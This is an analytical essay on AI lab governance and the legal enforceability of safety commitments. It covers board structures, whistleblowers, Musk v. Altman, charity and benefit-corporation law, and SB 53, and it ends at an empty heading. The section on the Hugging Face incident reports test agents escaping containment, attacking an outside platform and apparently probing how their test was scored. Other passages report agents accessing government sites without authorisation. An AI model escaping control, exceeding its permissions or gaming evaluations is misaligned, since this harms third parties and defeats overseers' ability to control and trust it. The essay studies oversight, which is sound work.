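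## Who enforces safety commitments inside a lab, and how far labs have kept them

A safety framework delays a release only if someone at the lab concludes that the model has crossed a threshold and persuades the people who set the launch date to postpone it. That person has a manager and probably owns shares in the company. So whether a lab keeps its safety commitments depends a good deal on who can block a release and who can fire them for doing so.

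### How a release decision moves through three labs

The table follows one decision through each lab: whether to release a model that may have crossed a capability threshold.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | OpenAI's testers, sometimes with outsiders | Anthropic's staff, with outside review in some cases | Google DeepMind's testers |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | The staff who prepare the risk assessment | Internal safety councils |
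| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's management, once a council approves the safety plan |
| Who can overrule them? | The company's board and, on one reading of the attorneys general's terms, the Foundation | The company's board | Alphabet's board |
| Who chooses the overseers? | The Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the rest | Alphabet's shareholders |

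The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the chief executive, so they can't stop a release that he wants. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, but the Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, so the people who review a release a second time may have already accepted it.

It is also unclear which decisions reach the committee. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If managers choose which determinations to send, the committee will not see releases that they think don't need its review.

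Christiano will probably speak up on the committee. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But he too will depend on OpenAI's staff to tell him what their tests found.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in 2026. Soon after the company released GPT-5.6, its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left, and it put the safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a say in models and launches much earlier. He may be right, since a flaw is usually easier to fix early, but the department now answers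 to someone who is also responsible for research.

A second change is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Either way, OpenAI moved its safety department without publishing a new version of its framework, which shows that a lab can change who applies its rules without changing the rules themselves.

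At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive and so has some power to refuse, though the company could presumably replace the officer with someone more agreeable. The board is above them both and has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health, chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

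Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees may be equipped to choose sensible directors, but they would be at a disadvantage if they had to decide whether Amodei had misread a test result.

Because the Trust controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, which has a veto over one of the Trust's four seats.

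The Trust is much better placed to choose cautious directors in advance than to stop a particular launch. If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release a reckless model that Friday, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to overrule Amodei, all within four days.

Google DeepMind is subject to the least outside control of the three. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, the response plan for a model near a threshold went to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google's management can reorganise. Someone who thought management was being reckless would have to appeal to Alphabet's board, and no trust or foundation has a say in who sits on it.

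### Staff who speak up and outsiders who check

All these overseers rely on employees to report problems. OpenAI commits to investigating concerns that staff raise about its framework. In October 2024, Anthropic promised its staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to take reports about the officer to the board. California law also protects some employees who report serious risks.

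Speaking up seems to have worked for OpenAI's researchers in September 2026. The company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns they had raised, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

In October, however, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers. Axadle reported the reason as mishandling sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, gave their side:

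- Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an investigation into a serious incident that July. He wrote that he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing as the investigation went on.
- Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He wrote that he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
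- Jasmine Wang had accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email, through access that she had already asked the IT department to remove. She wrote that she told the executive within minutes.

The letter is one side's account, and people can break a confidentiality rule in good faith. But the researchers' main worry doesn't depend on who was right in each case. They wrote that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A researcher who can't tell which conversations with METR might get her fired will probably avoid some of them, including ones the Safety and Security Committee would have wanted her to have.

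Outside evaluators have a similar weakness because they usually need the lab's permission for access. On 12 September, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to narrow that access.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also depends on labs' goodwill. It tests models before release, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that it can't compel a lab to disclose anything and can't block a release it considers unsafe. Labs can also stop cooperating at any time.

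### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had lost its confidence. The board could do this because it had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, then campaigned for his return. OpenAI reinstated him five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

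No written safety rule required the dismissal. OpenAI had not yet published its Preparedness Framework, and the board's stated reason was about Altman, not the dangers of any model. The episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI broke a safety commitment, but much better evidence of the limits of legal power. The directors had every right to dismiss Altman, but he was not as easy to replace as they were, in the terms that Biddle and his co-authors apply to ethics offices. Much of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had no duty to put humanity first.

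Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. He was partly right, because the Trust elects directors but doesn't run the company, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely. But directors the Trust elected could still dismiss a popular chief executive, and Anthropic's staff and investors could then put similar pressure on them.

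Staff can also push a company towards caution. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues. A board that wanted to slow down in 2026 might have found more support among employees than the directors did in 2023, though it is easier for an employee to sign a petition than to accept a fall in the value of her shares.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

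In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what it thought was a closed environment. Two models escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was running the test, but it didn't work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It published its account in August.

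METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, also published reports on the incident that August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR judged that the participating agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. It reached its own conclusions, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate.

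It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its own rules. The clause that seems most relevant, on safeguards during development, covers only models classified as Critical, and OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical until September. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the clause even though the models escaped.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Balesni co-authored, had already warned of this gap, saying that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Internal deployment means a lab's use of its own AI systems before or instead of releasing them. The paper recommended that labs extend their frameworks to cover this use, test models for covert scheming before using them internally, and set up a board and a team to supervise internal use. The Hugging Face agents were in a test, not in everyday use, but the same reasoning applies because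 a model can do harm before it reaches customers.

OpenAI's response suggests that its earlier precautions were inadequate. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on closed environments alone. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, and it thinks labs should train such models without live internet access. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which may partly explain why OpenAI hadn't monitored so widely before.

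On the general-ethics view, OpenAI owed Hugging Face care regardless of the gap in the framework, because Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiment. California has since sued over the incident.

### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times over the following months. When it announced the August pause, it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, so managers acted before the framework required them to halt.

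In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. In another case, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

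The framework arguably required this pause. Astra was by then a Critical model, so OpenAI needed adequate safeguards during development, and the incidents were evidence that it didn't have them. OpenAI hasn't made this argument. According to InfoCom, it presents the pause as a costly choice made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Managers also kept control of when the pause would end, since OpenAI promised to resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards and named no test for that confidence.

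On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Associated Press called this a delay, while Israel National News reported that OpenAI had decided not to release the model.

A written rule applied here: OpenAI may not release a model with High or Critical abilities without adequate safeguards. But the published framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its instructions before its safeguards count as inadequate, so OpenAI's own staff had to set that threshold.

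The decision is still the best public evidence that safety staff at OpenAI have some power. Managers gave up a planned release on the eve of the company's annual developers' conference after researchers raised concerns. If the safety office had been purely for show, managers would probably have overruled it. But they may also have had other motives, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and the industry was under pressure to show that it could police itself. It isn't possible to tell from this one case how much the safety office influenced the decision.

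Anthropic's delay in November was more clearly a choice. Its policy no longer included the pledge to pause, and nothing else in it required the company to postpone pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

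Besides delaying its next model by six weeks, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that it was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. The prospectus had warned new shareholders that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, as NDTV Profit noted.

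These decisions suggest that labs will sometimes give something up for safety. But managers made them by choice, not to keep a commitment. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know that OpenAI and Anthropic would pause next time too, and neither has promised that in terms an outsider could check. Outsiders also hear mainly about the pauses that companies announce. If a safety team asked for a delay in 2026 and was refused, there may be no public record of it.

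### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it checks every company against the same eight commitments to the US government. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

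The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, about 76%. The whole team then discussed the remaining scores until everyone agreed.

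The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3% (4 points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain this, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

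The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. With three indicators worth one point each, the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest with two points each, so Amazon and Google, the only others above zero, must have had one each. That makes eight points, or 16.7%, while an average of 22.9% would require 11.

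The companies had committed to empowering their trust and safety teams. To score this commitment, the researchers looked for documents showing that a company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, in part because they made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, did not earn it, but they were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

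The scores can overstate how well companies did. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, but half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when a company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned its child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

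A point also doesn't show that the commitment changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. Measuring the commitments' effect would have required knowing what each company would have done without them.

### What a company's silence proves

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted on the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish what they had done. A company might also have good reason not to publish details of its security, because they would help thieves.

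The more likely a company would be to disclose a safeguard if it had one, the stronger the evidence from its silence that it doesn't. Suppose half of all companies have a certain safeguard, and no company claims a safeguard it lacks. The table shows how likely a company is to have the safeguard if it has published nothing about it.

| Share of companies with the safeguard that would disclose it | Chance that a silent company has it |
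|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |

In the middle row, out of 100 companies, 50 have the safeguard and 30 of them disclose it. Of the 70 that stay silent, 20 (29%) have it. Silence is strong evidence that a safeguard is missing if companies are nearly always willing to disclose it, but almost no evidence if they hardly ever are.

Programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws belong near the top of the table, since a company that wants reports has to tell people it will pay for them. Yet eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34.4%. Defences against insiders are closer to the bottom. But Anthropic said it had an insider risk programme without describing how to get round it, so security doesn't require the other companies to say nothing at all.

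The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks, so failing to publish one is itself a breach. Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI signed in May 2024, but METR's December 2025 list still showed no framework from any of them, ten months after the deadline. Of the twenty companies on that list, twelve had published a framework for severe risks, but only nine had published one with the capability thresholds that the commitments call for.

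Those figures measure only paperwork. The companies also made a harder promise at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. An outsider would have to know what each company's tests had found and what its managers did next to check whether it kept that promise.

### A failing grade for accountability

Rost gives the labs' voluntary commitments his lowest rating for accountability, "failing". The rating covers the White House and Seoul commitments and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By his standard, outsiders must be able to see what a lab does, the lab must have to justify itself before a competent body, and that body must be able to impose consequences. He judges that the commitments meet none of these requirements. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, for example, no outside body could object, demand reasons or punish the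 company.

For comparison, Rost rates five other arrangements in the same way. The American medical device regulator gets "strong" because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. Britain's AI Security Institute gets "adequate", mainly because it publishes its evaluations and answers to Parliament.

The ratings are one person's judgements, made with a scheme he designed, and he asks other analysts to repeat them. He also concedes that his six cases can't show why the labs do so badly. It may be hard to hold anyone to account for systems that overseers struggle to understand, or the commitments may fail because they are voluntary.

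Outsiders can now see somewhat more than Rost said they could, although mostly when a lab lets them in. METR and Redwood published their own accounts of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's Trust can now request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Later events have done less to weaken his point about consequences. METR could tell the public that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack, but it had no power to make the company change anything.

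## Whether a court can hold a lab to its mission

A court, unlike METR, could force a lab to change its conduct if someone with the right to sue proved that the lab had broken a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose. American law offers two main ways to argue this. Charity law protects assets given for a purpose, and covers the OpenAI Foundation. Public benefit corporation law governs how directors weigh a company's purpose against its shareholders' returns, and covers Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Neither gives anyone much legal power over Google DeepMind, because it belongs to a conventional corporation.

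### Charity law

A charitable trust consists of assets held for a charitable purpose, and the people who control them may not use them for anything else. If a donor gives money to run a free hospital, the trustees can't use it to open a casino, even if the casino would be very profitable. Directors of a nonprofit corporation have a similar duty to follow the purpose stated in its articles of incorporation.

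A nonprofit hospital's future patients usually can't sue, because nobody can identify them in advance, so state attorneys general sue on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, that office has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in California, including out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

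In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, both attorneys general told OpenAI's board that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce this (MLex, 2025). No court has tested their interpretation. But it makes the absence of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission less important, because the officials best placed to sue already think the mission requires safety.

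### Public benefit corporation law

Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that the directors of these companies must weigh investors' returns, the public benefit, and the interests of people the company materially affects. The company must report on its progress at least once every two years, but nobody has to audit the report. The Delaware Code lets the company choose whether to publish the report and whether to measure itself against an outside standard.

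Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this balancing duty, not the people harmed by a bad decision. Justia's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) gives the threshold as 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

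A claimant can need a far smaller stake in a listed company than in an unlisted one. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its value rose to around $2 trillion, so a 2% stake would have been worth $40 billion. But a claimant needed only $2 million of stock, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. The Hindustan Times reported that the company and existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares in the offering, enough for more than 40,000 holdings of that size. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026. While it remains unlisted, a claimant needs the full 2%, or about $17 billion at that valuation.

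According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*, shareholders with a large enough holding must also meet the usual conditions for a derivative action, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. They generally must have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a campaigner can't buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release and sue over it. They must also ask the board to act first, or explain why asking would be pointless. Any damages normally go to the company.

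### What a claimant would have to prove

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical lab whose purpose is to benefit humanity, is a listed public benefit corporation. It releases its model three months before the safeguards are ready. A shareholder with $3 million of stock, bought long before the release, claims that the directors neglected safety.

She must show that Alder's directors failed to balance the three interests, which is much harder than showing that they made a bad decision. Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. If the minutes show that the directors never asked for the test results, she has a reasonable case. If they read the results, discussed the danger to people who depend on the power grid, and voted to release anyway, she will probably lose, even if most safety researchers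 think the decision was wrong.

A shareholder who sues to stop an early release may well be acting against her own financial interest, since the release could raise the value of her stock. Public benefit law lets investors enforce a duty that exists partly to protect other people from investors' interests. Some investors would still sue, such as employees who own shares and fear a catastrophe, or a pension fund that would lose more from a blackout than it gained from one company's early release.

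If Alder instead belonged to a charitable foundation, an attorney general could sue without owning any shares. She would have to show that the foundation's directors had used its assets or powers for something other than its purpose, or had been disloyal or careless in pursuing it. Diverted money can be traced through bank records, but neglect of safety is harder to prove because the directors can usually say they honestly thought the release would benefit humanity. Evidence that they had let the company ignore their safety committee would be much stronger than evidence that the committee had accepted too much risk.

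The few court decisions on public benefit corporations give claimants little help. CNA reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that such a company does not have to get the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. That ruling protects directors who put something ahead of price, but it doesn't require them to.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court that August. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by becoming a money-making business, that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach through its investments.

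Musk asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

The trust claim depended on whether Musk's donations had created a trust. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win and it was unclear whether a trust existed. In January 2026, she refused to end the case without a trial because there was enough evidence for a jury to consider, but she did not decide whether a trust existed.

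The three-week trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it. It also argued that its mission had not changed and that the nonprofit still ran the company. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes testimony that the arm had "generated value for the non-profit". That is relevant to whether someone stole a charity's assets, but a foundation can become very rich while neglecting safety.

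On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it. She accepted it and dismissed the claims, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cutoff dates of August 2021 for the first claim (the trust), August 2022 for the second (enrichment) and November 2021 for the third (Microsoft's role). Jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates, so he had sued too late. They therefore did not have to decide whether a trust existed, and neither they nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had breached its mission.

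Both sides claimed more than the verdict supported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which doesn't show that his claim was insincere or wrong. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" and that OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", which is closer to what the jury decided, but he also said that anyone following the case in detail knew Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which nobody had ruled on.

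Even a complete victory for Musk would have helped safety campaigners only indirectly. He complained about who profited from OpenAI and did not ask the court to decide whether the company had tested a model properly or released it too soon. A ruling that his donations had created a trust would have helped other donors, but they would still have had to show that careless releases violated the trust's terms.

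Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so. International Business Times Australia reported an appeal in July 2026, but in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. If Musk won on the time limit, the appeals court would probably send the case back for a decision on the claims themselves.

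### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did by suing. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring, on conditions that Delaware summarised in an announcement and California set out in a signed memorandum.

| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The company and the Foundation have the same mission | The same |
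| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The same |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions | It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds |
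| Notice | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a material weakening of the Foundation's special shares, or a headquarters move out of California | Advance notice of significant governance changes |
| Oversight | Annual public reports and regular meetings with the attorney general's office | The committee's chair can attend all the company's board meetings and see its safety information (also in California's terms) |
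| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | The announcement names no court |

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public benefit law because it requires OpenAI's directors to pursue a single aim, without weighing investors' returns against safety as Anthropic's directors may. CNA confirms that the rule is in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so the company can't drop it just by changing its website.

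The committee's right to halt releases is also unusually strong. In the opening case, it could make OpenAI wait for better safeguards even if the company's testers thought the model fell below every capability threshold. But the conditions don't require the committee to use this power. California could complain if OpenAI took the power away or withheld safety information from the chair. The state would have a much harder time complaining if the committee reviewed a reckless release and allowed it.

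California gets 21 days' notice of a proposed change, and its attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine it. But to stop the change, he would probably have to persuade a judge within those three weeks or persuade OpenAI to wait. The Foundation also keeps its control over the company only while it holds its special Class N shares, and the memorandum allows the Foundation's board to give them up. The board might have to notify California if it did so, but it would not need the state's permission.

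Small differences between the two states' wording could also matter. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano can be one of them. California asked for at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count because he joined later. California may not have intended that, and a lawsuit over it seems very unlikely.

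Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California memorandum, so campaigners and the public probably can't sue under it. It can end only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to release the company. The current attorneys general of California and Delaware both reserve the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California took OpenAI to court in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident.

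Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooks the directors' dismissal of Altman in 2023, but that dismissal was reversed within five days, so it does little to weaken his argument. After the deal, the news site CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the Foundation's independence, but the company did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

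### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published a preliminary share prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI was also planning to go public but does not seem to have published one. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has a strong reason to describe its duties there cautiously.

Anthropic made its purpose very prominent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose". But Anthropic also warned, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Given that warning, anyone who bought shares believing that the company had guaranteed a benefit to humanity would have trouble justifying that belief.

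The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that, in a September draft, Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares. CNA adds that, according to Anthropic, directors might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour and are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. An investor who lost money because Anthropic delayed a model would therefore have a weak complaint. So would an investor who thought Anthropic should have delayed a model it released, provided the directors had considered the question.

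Anthropic disclosed much more about the dangers than about what it would spend to reduce them. It acknowledged that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

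Anthropic also wrote in the draft that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Directors could cite this passage to justify releasing a model, just as they could cite the company's purpose to justify holding one back. Mowshowitz thinks the version published in October plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. That may be right, but lawyers write prospectuses to limit liability, so the wording is weak evidence of what directors would do.

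Anthropic also presented its mission as good for business. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that the company listed drifting from its mission under competitive pressure as a risk, because this could damage a culture it considers crucial to its success. Directors can use this to defend spending on safety even to investors who care only about profit. That argument is weaker when safety would cost the company more than its culture is worth.

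### Standing, time limits and vague wording

Standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, excludes far more people than the other two obstacles. The table shows who could sue OpenAI or Anthropic for failing its purpose, and leaves out ordinary claims for injury, which don't depend on the lab's mission.

| Claimant | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Yes, to enforce the Foundation's charitable duties or the 2025 conditions | Much less scope, because no charity controls the company |
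| Donor | Possibly, if the donation created a trust | Not applicable to investors, who bought shares |
| Shareholder with $2 million of stock | Not over the balancing duty while OpenAI is unlisted, unless part of a group with 2% | Yes, if the other conditions for a derivative action are met |
| Ventilator patient | No | No |

The patient has the most to lose but has no right to enforce either company's mission. Still, standing to sue is less of an obstacle than it was a few years ago. Anthropic's listing gave thousands of potential investors a way to meet the ownership threshold, and OpenAI's restructuring gave California a written agreement to enforce. OpenAI's shareholders are in a less certain legal position. The 2% ownership rule applies to suits over the balancing duty, but no court seems to have decided whether it also applies to a claim that directors broke the separate rule to consider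 only the mission in safety decisions.

Musk's claims failed because he filed them too late, but time limits should matter less in most safety cases. They are hardest to meet when the complaint is about gradual change. A suit filed when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 might have been premature because no harm had occurred yet, and one filed after the business was worth hundreds of billions of dollars might have been too late. A dangerous model is released on a particular date, so a claimant knows when to act, although a lab could make the breach hard to discover by concealing its test results. Attorneys general also have longer to sue than private claimants in some cases, and California's has ten years to bring many charitable trust claims.

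A vaguely worded mission rarely keeps a case out of court, but it makes the case hard to win. A judge can recognise an extreme breach of a duty to benefit humanity, such as selling a model to terrorists. She would be much more reluctant to decide that a 0.5% risk of disaster was acceptable and a 0.6% risk was not, especially if the directors had taken advice. A clearer mission would help claimants more than a longer time limit for suing, at least in disputes over individual releases.

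OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is easier for a judge to apply because it forbids deciding for a certain reason instead of requiring a result, so the judge wouldn't need to know what benefits humanity. If an OpenAI director wrote in an email that she had voted to release an unsafe model to meet a revenue target, the email would be strong evidence that she had broken the rule. An Anthropic director who wrote the same email could reply that investors' returns are one of the interests she has to balance.

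## Whether the law can hold a lab to its safety framework

A court can judge compliance with a safety framework more easily than compliance with a mission. A judge can often tell whether a lab ran a test it had promised to run, even when they can't tell whether a release benefited humanity. But a lab writes its framework voluntarily, so the framework is legally binding only if some other law attaches consequences to breaking it.

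In California, two kinds of law can hold a lab to its safety framework. SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Much older laws against deception forbid businesses to mislead the public, and a lab may be doing that if it publishes a framework and doesn't follow it.

Suppose a large developer, Birch, publishes a rule in its safety framework that it will run 1,000 simulated attacks before each release. It means to keep the rule but runs short of time and stops at 400. Birch has broken SB 53 because it failed to follow its own framework. It hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, because it was sincere when it wrote the rule. If it then told customers that the model had passed every test in the framework, the state could accuse it of deception as well.

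### What SB 53 requires

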